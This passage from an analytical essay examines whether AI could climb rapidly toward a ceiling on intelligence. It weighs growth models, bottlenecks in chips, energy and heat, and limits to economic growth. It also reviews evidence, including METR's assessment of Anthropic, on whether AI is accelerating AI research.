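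Bostrom models the rate at which AI improves as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He assumes that effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, so the rate grows with the square of intelligence (r = 2). He bases the assumption about recalcitrance on Moore's law. If AI has doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, improvement must have been getting easier.

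Thorstad replies that both claims are false. The number of transistors on the best chips has grown by a factor of 33 million since 1972, but computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent. The effort was not constant either, because the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. That rise is strong evidence against Bostrom's assumption that improvement gets easier.

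The same figures are much less damaging to the other models. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced about 21 doublings in transistors per chip between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That is about five doublings in transistors for each doubling of research, so r on Forethought's definition would be about 5, well above the threshold. If AI could have replaced the chip researchers, and better chips had immediately meant more AI researchers, the growth equation predicts rapid acceleration despite the steep fall in research productivity. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but that alone doesn't settle whether growth slows. It is more doubtful that better chips could immediately add researchers, since companies first have to build factories and make the chips.

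Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is therefore a more serious objection. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. So if a tenth of a one-year round can't be sped up, every round must take at least about five weeks. Forty doublings would then take at least four years instead of forty, or at least twenty if half of each round can't be sped up.

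Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to also shorten experiments and training runs, which would reduce the share of the work that is hard to speed up. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate about whether a shortage of computing power would still stop a software explosion. A bottleneck rules out Bostrom's vertical curve, but a climb of four years, or even twenty, would be short by historical standards.

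Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so part of that result comes from the choice of scale, but the other fields don't use such ratings.

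If each thousandfold increase in effective compute adds one equal step of intelligence, intelligence rises steadily under exponential growth in effective compute, with no explosion, but accelerates under hyperbolic growth. With r at 1.2 and the initial growth in the table, the first step takes 5.4 years, the second 16 months, the third four months and the fourth one month. Thorstad's objection is therefore very effective against people who infer an explosion from exponential trends in hardware, but less effective against models in which the trend itself speeds up. People who use those models still need some reason to think that four such steps would amount to superintelligence.

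### What a ceiling does to the climb

Finally, Thorstad argues that any path to better AI eventually meets physical limits, as transistors have now that they are only about ten atoms wide. All the models can include such a limit, but raising it lengthens the climb in some models and shortens it in others.

With r at 1.2, each thousandfold rise takes a quarter as long as the one before, so raising the ceiling from a million to a trillion times human level adds only about five months to the climb. With r at 1, the higher ceiling adds 20 years. With r at 0.8, each thousandfold rise takes four times as long as the last, and the higher ceiling adds about 1,700 years. In that case a civilisation could improve its AI for centuries without the ceiling making a noticeable difference.

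If the ceiling were only a thousand times human level, the climb would take between 5 and 22 years for all three values of r. The low ceiling would explain the short climb without an intelligence explosion. The second and third premises of the argument are therefore hard to satisfy together unless growth accelerates or starts very fast, because a higher ceiling makes the climb larger but also longer.

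If each generation of AI takes some minimum time, the climb falls between these extremes. Once AI is doubling its ability every month and can't go any faster, each further thousandfold rise takes ten months. Jafari and colleagues show how limits on power, cooling and memory could guarantee that AI never "runs away", meaning that its ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. That guarantee still allows exponential growth, and an AI that doubled its ability every month would become a trillion times more able in 40 months.

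## What would slow the climb, and what do measurements show so far?

A trillionfold rise in AI ability takes seven years in some growth models and centuries in others, but most of these models cover only software improvements. Approaching the physical limits on intelligence would also require better chips, more factories to make them and much more energy, all of which take longer to put in place than an AI program takes to train.

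### How quickly each input could grow

Software can improve as fast as developers can train and test new models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. That is a new model every month or two, but getting from an idea to a better model can take longer because the training runs may have overlapped. AI researchers might cut the cycle to a few weeks by learning more from small experiments. They would still have to wait for training, because finishing a three-month run in one day takes about ninety times as many chips.

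A chip design is a set of files, so AI could in principle produce one in days instead of the year or more that engineers need. But manufacturing the chip then takes a silicon wafer through hundreds of steps, usually over about three months. Even with instant design, each generation of chips would take a few months unless AI also found a quicker way to make them.

New chip factories take at least about two years to build. They need extremely clean rooms and machines that only a few companies know how to make. Until new factories open, the existing ones limit how many chips are available for AI, however good the designs are.

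A solar farm can be built in about a year, while a nuclear plant usually takes much longer. A solar panel also needs about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so a solar industry that ran entirely on its own output couldn't double much faster than once a year.

Sustained growth at that speed would need machines that build more machines. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made nothing but more buildings and equipment, their stock would have doubled in a little over two years. Efficient AI management might cut this to one year. Physics allows much faster doubling, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in a few days. But no one has yet built a machine that can gather raw materials and copy itself.

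Computers on Earth also have to get rid of their heat. In a speculative essay, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that this will be the main limit on AI in the coming decades. Solar power mostly redirects heat that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but nuclear and fossil power add new heat. If people used sixty times as much energy as they do now, and none of it came from sunlight, the extra heat would equal about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the planet by more than half a degree. At 3 percent growth a year, energy use would take about 140 years to reach that level. Heat would become a problem within decades only if energy use grew far faster than it ever has.

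A computer in orbit doesn't warm the Earth, but with no air or water to carry its heat away, it can only radiate that heat. A flat panel at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt computer needs more than a square kilometre of panel. The speed of building in space would depend on how quickly machines there could make more machines, and on travel times between planets, which are now months or years. Doubling once a year would be very fast, though nothing in physics rules it out.

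Outside the solar system, the speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can grow. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and more than 70,000 to reach the far side of the galaxy. The resources of a steadily spreading civilisation grow only with the cube of time, so each doubling takes about a quarter as long as the civilisation has already spent expanding. After 1,000 years of expansion, the next doubling takes about 260 years, and after 10,000 years it takes about 2,600.

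### A quick start and a long finish

The table applies a faster and a slower growth rate to each part of Davidson's estimate of 32 orders of magnitude.

| Input | Orders of magnitude | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 years, at 10 times a year | 25 years, at 3 times a year |
| Chips | 6 | 20 years, at a doubling a year | 34 years, at 1.5 times a year |
| Solar energy on Earth, and a larger share for AI | 5 | 17 years, at a doubling a year | 390 years, at 3 percent a year |
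| The sun's whole output | 9 | 30 years, at a doubling a year | 700 years, at 3 percent a year |
| All energy | 14 | 47 years | 1,100 years |

The slower rate for software is close to the historical one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. The faster rate assumes that AI speeds up the research substantially. The slower rate for energy, 3 percent a year, is slightly faster than world energy use grew in the twentieth century. It is too slow in one respect, because AI's share of the world's electricity can rise much faster than the total. But even if AI reached that larger share within ten years, the remaining 12 orders of magnitude would take more than 900 years.

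Suppose all the inputs start growing at once. In the slower case, AI covers nearly 17 of the 32 orders of magnitude in the first 25 years, almost entirely through software and chips, and the remaining 15 take more than a thousand years. In the faster case, AI covers 19 orders in 12 years and the rest in another 35. So the climb could be very fast at first and very slow later, with more than half of it happening within one person's lifetime and the end coming long after.

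The premise that the climb is short is therefore much easier to defend if the ceiling is the best software can do on Earth's chips. If the ceiling includes the sun's whole output, a short climb also requires the energy industry to double every year or so for half a century.

Spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for long either. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest about $760 billion in 2026, according to *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a Korea Times opinion piece by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale. If that sum grew 2.5 times a year, as spending on AI hardware recently has, it would exceed the world's annual economic output within six years. Genewein and colleagues write that if investment slowed, better hardware and algorithms would still make a given AI system at least four times cheaper to run each year, and about a million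 times cheaper after ten years. But more advanced systems might need much more computation.

### What intelligence can't hurry

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks how much each extra bit of intelligence helps, and what holds progress back once intelligence is plentiful. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so biologists have to wait for results. Clinical trials and laws also slow progress, often for good reasons. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, and they lack data from accelerators.

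Amodei, an optimist, thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and he expects AI to get around some of the obstacles over time. But that is only a tenfold speed-up, even with millions of AI systems that each outperform a Nobel laureate.

Mukunda gives an example from the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80 percent. If an AI had done all the thinking at Los Alamos in an afternoon, the United States would still have had to build the plants. The comparison works less well for AI research, because the data centres already exist and better software makes them more productive immediately.

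Other frictions apply to AI research itself. Good training data could run out, although Genewein and colleagues think AI might replace it by learning from its own actions in simulations and the real world. Research could still need people if AI lacks the judgement to choose which ideas to pursue. Even AI systems that were excellent researchers would need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become very good at narrow research tasks without improving much at the broader work that matters to the economy. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow explosive growth into an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows at what level growth would slow.

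Outside the laboratories, progress in AI has so far changed less than many people expected. In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that employment had not changed much and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. This was soon after an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Smith mentions two explanations: bottlenecks such as slow government, and the possibility that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns. A third is that companies need more than a few months to reorganise their work around a new technology.

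### Longer tasks

Most measurements of AI progress cover software and the models it produces. One of the best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The newsletter Understanding AI gives estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled about every six months before o1 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

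The later figures are less reliable. Philip Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that 12 hours is close to the longest time METR's tasks can measure. Longer tasks are expensive to write and check, so METR has few of them, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The faster doubling may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue have all been growing about tenfold a year, but that the match is probably a coincidence. If time horizons do depend closely on effective compute, their growth will slow when companies can no longer multiply their spending on chips.

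Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to past results and checked which best predicted results it had left out. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause appeared to be reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new method like this can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

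### What Anthropic has reported

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, another writer on AI, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the research are no harder to hand over to Claude than the first.

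Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the code was as good as before, standard economic models still imply that researchers got more than twice as much done, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

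Anthropic's staff believe that AI helps them even more than that. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026 the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average for the next model, Mythos, was four times. By October, the average in informal Slack polls was about 12 times. Todd doubts the gains are that large, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in one of its risk reports, where Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

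Even if the staff are right about their own productivity, the company's progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff who did everything four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster. In August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

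### METR's investigation

A small team from METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data. The company shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computation and staffing, and internal survey results. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

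Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into one index, which has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

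This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has serious limits. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

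Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but wrote that many of its conclusions match his own.

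Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. In his model, the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computation for research)^0.45

Doubling research labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times faster, while doubling both labour and the computation used for experiments doubles the pace. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computation for their experiments. If Anthropic did so, less than half of the acceleration came directly from AI. The computation METR ruled out as the cause was for training models, not for testing researchers' ideas. Tadepalli's correction matters for the rest of the climb because a company can copy AI researchers almost instantly, but not the chips they need for experiments.

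METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

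If software efficiency improved twice as fast as its historical rate of 3 times a year, the 12 orders of magnitude in the table would take about 13 years instead of 25. If the pace then doubled every year, they would take less than four years.

### Does the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-time increase. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for infectious diseases, which compares how strongly better AI speeds up research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. METR's doubling doesn't show whether the number is above 1, because progress can be rapid while it is still below 1, and it can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

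Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that researchers can try to measure. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computation stopped growing. Better algorithms affect later progress directly, by making the next improvement harder or easier to find, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that helps with the research. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. With A for the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ for the rate at which it improves and C for the capability of AI, progress sustains its own acceleration if

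ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect and the product is the indirect one. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8. This total plays the same role as r in the growth equation, so percentage growth slows in this example.

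Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15 percent. By this estimate the acceleration doesn't sustain itself, but the gain per point appears to be rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass 15 percent soon.

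The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the threshold is much further away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Both estimates date from September 2026, and the large gap between them suggests that neither is precise.

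Naam mainly argues that each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computation and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar case. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the one before. Their model implies that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises both arguments, along with Naam's claim that there was no sign yet of faster progress.

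METR's report came out two months after Naam's essay and is good evidence against that last claim, at least for one company. It is much weaker evidence against the argument from diminishing returns. If Anthropic used several times as many resources to get twice the progress, Naam, Garicano and Imas could all be right that each further gain takes more resources. But that doesn't rule out an explosion if AI adds research labour quickly enough. The sceptics need to show that it won't, and the data that could settle this are mostly private.

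The report still surprised many people who follow the subject. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Several forecasters have since brought forward their estimates of when AI will automate AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superintelligence that can do this in 2027 at somewhat under half.

### Deliberate slowing

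People could also decide to slow the climb. On 12 September 2026, while METR was still measuring Anthropic's acceleration, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed.

A pause would matter most early in the climb. If software were about to improve by 12 orders of magnitude in 12 years, a five-year pause would make that stage 40 percent longer. The same pause would lengthen a thousand-year energy build-out by only 0.5 percent.

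Governments can control the slow inputs more easily than the fast ones. Chip factories take years to build, and large data centres are hard to hide, but a better training method can fit on a memory stick. Tadepalli argues that his result favours rules that limit computation for research. Such rules would work well if experiments are a bottleneck, but less well if AI learned to get the same information from smaller experiments. Limiting only training could make the later climb steeper, because companies that kept building data centres during a pause would restart with far more computation than they had before it.

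A slowdown also has to include everyone who could otherwise race ahead, and it has to last. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has called for a pause until developers are much better at security and at making AI systems do what people intend. Such a pause could last months or decades, depending on progress in safety research.

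## Does a ceiling mean that the rise can happen only once?

A pause can delay the rise, but if intelligence has a ceiling, the rise has to end. According to the fifth line of the argument, this makes the rise a unique episode. Several writers have made a similar case about economic growth without assuming anything about AI. They point out that even modest growth reaches absurd totals within a few thousand years.

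### The argument from finite growth

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's world economy.

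He adapted the calculation from *Limits to growth* (2009) by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson started from the recent growth of the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years. Ten thousand years at that pace would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰. Even if the economy used all the matter within a million light years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. After only 3,000 years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of one person.

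The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), makes a similar calculation for energy. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, it increases tenfold every century. In just over 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and by then the waste heat would be enough to boil the oceans. In 1,300 years it would exceed the sun's whole output, and 1,100 years after that, the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy. Murphy adds that the last step is impossible, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

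Faster growth would end sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years. He expects growth to slow down, to speed up until it hits a limit, or to end in a collapse.

In *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), Magnus Vinding goes further and calls the present an "extremely special time", because a civilisation that lasted a trillion years would have grown by far the fastest in the few centuries around now.

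8,200 years is almost nothing compared with a trillion years, but it is longer than recorded history. Karnofsky claims only that this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, and that it could be the fastest if growth explodes. The limits on growth aren't enough to single out one of those centuries without a separate reason to expect an explosion.

### Has growth already peaked?

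Vinding also warns that the fastest growth may already be over. The world economy grew by almost 6 percent a year around 1965. By 2012 it had doubled three times, but growth had fallen to about 3.5 percent. Before the 1960s, growth had always been faster after three doublings, apart from brief fluctuations. Vinding therefore thinks it overconfident to be more than 90 percent sure that growth will ever be faster again.

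He sketches a model in which growth falls about as gradually as it rose. The growth rate drops to 1.8 percent by 2037 and 0.13 percent by 2992, while the economy gains nearly $3 trillion (in 1990 dollars) every year. He concedes that the past doesn't fit this symmetry well, since the three doublings before 1965 took 65 years and the three after it took 47.

An economy that gained $3 trillion a year forever would have no ceiling. It would take about 24,000 years to grow a thousandfold from its size in 2012, and another 24 million years to do so again. The 1960s would still hold the record for percentage growth, but every rise could be followed by another of the same proportion. A period can therefore have the fastest growth in history even if a rise of the same proportion can happen again.

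### Does value run out when atoms do?

A good song doesn't need more atoms than a bad one, so perhaps the economy could keep improving in quality after it had run out of matter. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan replies to Hanson by imagining a universe that contains one person and one excellent virtual reality machine. Inside the machine, that person is a god, so his standard of living might be enormous even though he and the machine use very few atoms.

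Hanson doubts that any virtual experience could be good enough. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to convey how good it would have to be. If an experience were worth 10⁷¹ times everything the world produces in a year, a person who didn't mind risk should accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If every atom in the galaxy were a person who took this gamble, they would probably all die.

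Karnofsky then supposes that one perfect second is worth as much as a year of today's world economy, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of perfect seconds. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach this value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) He admits that this doesn't prove growth must stop. But he thinks people who understood how to create so much value would do it quickly and then run into a limit, instead of improving by 2 percent a year for thousands of years.

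Murphy argues from prices. Suppose energy and materials stop growing when they make up half of the economy, while the total continues to grow tenfold every century. After 200 years, physical goods would account for only 0.5 percent of the economy, and one person could buy the world's entire supply and raise the price. Because nobody can live without food and energy, Murphy expects their prices to stop falling at some point, and growth in everything else to stop too. This seems less certain than his energy calculation. In rich countries, food has already fallen from most of a typical household's spending to a small part of it without anyone buying up the supply.

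The objection about value is weaker against limits on computing, because a computer needs energy no matter how much people value its results. Krauss and Starkman's limit on Moore's law depends on energy, not prices.

### What a ceiling adds

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding applies his view of growth to AI. If a million times as many programmers suddenly started to improve software, shortages of chips and energy would soon slow them down. He concludes that intelligence can explode only if the whole economy can. His conclusion is plausible for a climb all the way to the ceiling, but the early part of the climb could depend mostly on software, which can improve without new factories.

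If AI never falls back, it will pass human level only once, whether or not intelligence has a ceiling. Any quantity that only rises passes each level once. In the same way, a person would turn 18 only once even if people lived forever.

A ceiling does limit the size of later rises. Murphy gives the example of lighting. LEDs are about ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, and within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Engineers can still improve them, but not by another factor of ten.

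That tenfold improvement is the last of its size but not the only one, because incandescent bulbs were already more than ten times as efficient as candles. A child's height triples only once after birth, but before birth the same body grew about five-thousandfold in length, from a fertilised egg a tenth of a millimetre wide. A ceiling can rule out a comparable rise later, but there may already have been one.

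Even the guarantee about the future depends on how much room a rise leaves. Suppose the ceiling is twelve orders of magnitude above human level:

- If AI rises by three orders, nine are left, enough for three more rises of the same proportion.
- If it rises by five, seven are left, enough for one more.
- If it rises by seven, only five are left, so no later rise can match it.

A rise is therefore unrepeatable only if it covers more than half of the orders of magnitude between its starting point and the ceiling. AI might become superintelligent long before it has risen that far. If superintelligence were four orders above human level in this example, two more rises by the same factor could follow. The rise that most people mean by superintelligence could then be repeated, even though the whole climb to the ceiling could not.

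### Near or far, fast or slow

The table shows the average growth rate in four cases, which combine a near or far ceiling with a fast or slow climb. A near ceiling is ten times human level and a far one is a trillion times, on whatever scale turns out to be suitable. A fast climb takes ten years and a slow one takes ten thousand.

| | Fast climb | Slow climb |
|---|---|---|
| Near ceiling | 26 percent a year | A doubling every 3,000 years |
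| Far ceiling | 16-fold a year | A doubling every 250 years |

If the ceiling were near and AI climbed toward it quickly, AI would still improve more slowly than computation per dollar has for decades. No tenfold rise could follow, but a tenfold rise in ten years isn't unusual for a new technology. If the ceiling were near and AI climbed slowly, it would improve by less than 2 percent in a lifetime, and most people wouldn't notice.

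If the ceiling were far away and the climb slow, AI would improve by about 20 percent in a lifetime. The climb would be enormous and could happen only once, but it would last longer than civilisation has so far, and no generation would have much reason to think its own part special.

The episode that the argument describes requires both a ceiling far above AI's starting ability and a fast climb towards it. AI would then become a trillion times more able within ten years, and no similar rise could happen again unless ability first fell a long way.

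Davidson's estimate of 32 orders of magnitude in effective compute doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cases. At the slower growth rates in the previous section, effective compute grows by nearly 17 orders in the first 25 years and takes more than a thousand years to grow by the other 15. No later rise could then be as large as the first, which would cover just over half of the distance to the ceiling. But if the ceiling were only two orders higher, a rise as large as the first could follow.

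### Where human level falls on the curve

The climb may also have a fastest moment, but a ceiling gives no reason to expect it at human level. The simplest model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/C)

Here A is ability, C is the ceiling, and g is the growth rate when ability is far below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times human level, and AI starts at a thousandth of human level, with its ability doubling every year at first.

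| Year | Ability (human level = 1) | Growth rate per year | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 69.3 percent | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 1 | 69.2 percent | 0.7 |
| 20 | 500 | 34.7 percent | 173 |
| 26½ | 990 | 0.7 percent | 7 |

The growth rates are instantaneous and compound continuously, so a rate of 69 percent doubles ability in a year. Percentage growth is highest at the start and then falls. The annual gain peaks when ability is half the ceiling, where it equals gC/4. AI passes human level in year 10, when neither measure is at its peak. The annual gain would peak at human level only if the ceiling were exactly twice human ability.

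The world economy's percentage growth has also fallen while its yearly gain in dollars has risen. It grew almost 6 percent in 1965, adding about half a trillion dollars, and 3.5 percent in 2012, adding about 2 trillion.

If AI takes over AI research, percentage growth will peak later than the logistic curve implies. The peak won't necessarily come at human level, because AI might become able to do all of the research before or after it matches people at most other tasks.

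### A series of changes

Genewein and colleagues doubt that human-level AI will arrive in a single large step. They treat intelligence as a continuum, on which human level and superintelligence are regions without sharp borders.

The proposed routes from human-level AI to superintelligence include more computation and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI systems that work together, and AI that improves AI. Developers can follow all four at once, and progress on one can help the others. A new algorithm might transform mathematics in one decade, and better-organised groups of AI systems might transform medicine in the next.

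Even a single level of ability can change the world more than once as it gets cheaper. On the cautious assumption that the computing cost of a given task falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and less than $1,000 in ten. At first only governments and the largest companies could afford it. Small businesses could afford it a few years later, and then many individuals, even if the best AI systems had stopped improving.

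If AI covered twelve orders of magnitude in four bursts of three orders each, each of the first three would be followed by another just as large. Historians might still treat all four as one event, just as the name "Industrial Revolution" covers several generations of change, including the steam engine, the factory and the railway. Whether AI brings one threshold or several will depend partly on how finely people divide its history.

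### Earlier transitions

Some past changes look unrepeatable, though none of them required a ceiling. They happened once, or only a few times, because their results spread and lasted. All known life descends from a common ancestor. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but once it had spread, hardly anybody needed to invent it from scratch, and the same is true of the steam engine.

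Genewein and colleagues compare the ways AI could improve itself with three ways human abilities have grown. Genetic evolution changed the brain, culture passed on knowledge, and the division of labour gave some people time to specialise. They write that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm to survive, however many textbooks he had. Each process raised human abilities at its own pace. AI could use its own version of all three by rewriting its code, reusing earlier work and dividing tasks among many systems.

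In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson looks for a pattern in such changes. He describes a sequence of growth periods, each faster than the last, that begins with the largest animal brains and continues through humans, farming and industry. The world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years under industry.

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models two million years of estimated world output as a series of exponential growth periods. Hunting, farming and industry each multiplied output by a few hundred, and output grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. He says this "weakly suggests" that another period could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days.

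If superintelligence started such a period, it would be the latest in a series, not a unique threshold. The series probably couldn't continue for long, though. If the economy doubled every 15 days, the next hundredfold speed-up would make it double every three and a half hours, and the one after that every two minutes. Nobody knows how to build factories that fast. Even at a steady 15 days, the economy would get through Hanson's ten thousand years of growth in about 27 years, or more likely hit a limit first. So Hanson's pattern suggests that the next great transition would resemble the earlier ones but could be one of the last. Hanson also accepts that the economy may already be near its limits, in which case no faster period would follow.

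Other researchers see one continuous acceleration instead of separate periods. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* discusses both readings. In David Roodman's model, published by Open Philanthropy, a larger economy grows faster on average, and the projected curve becomes infinite this century. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* puts the date at 2052, give or take ten years, but predicts that physical limits will smooth the curve first and suggests that the change may already have begun. On this reading, the rise of AI would be the steep end of a process that started thousands of years ago, and human-level AI would be one point along it.

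We can't tell from the data which reading is right. Estimates of ancient output depend heavily on guesses about population, so several curves can fit them. In the forum discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a participant who had built such a model himself said the data were so bad that advanced mathematics may be no more useful than informal argument.

### A second climb

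AI progress could also stall well below the ceiling and resume later with a new method. Incandescent bulbs, for example, make light by heating a wire, which wastes most of their energy. No improvement to the wire could have made them as efficient as LEDs, which use a different technology.

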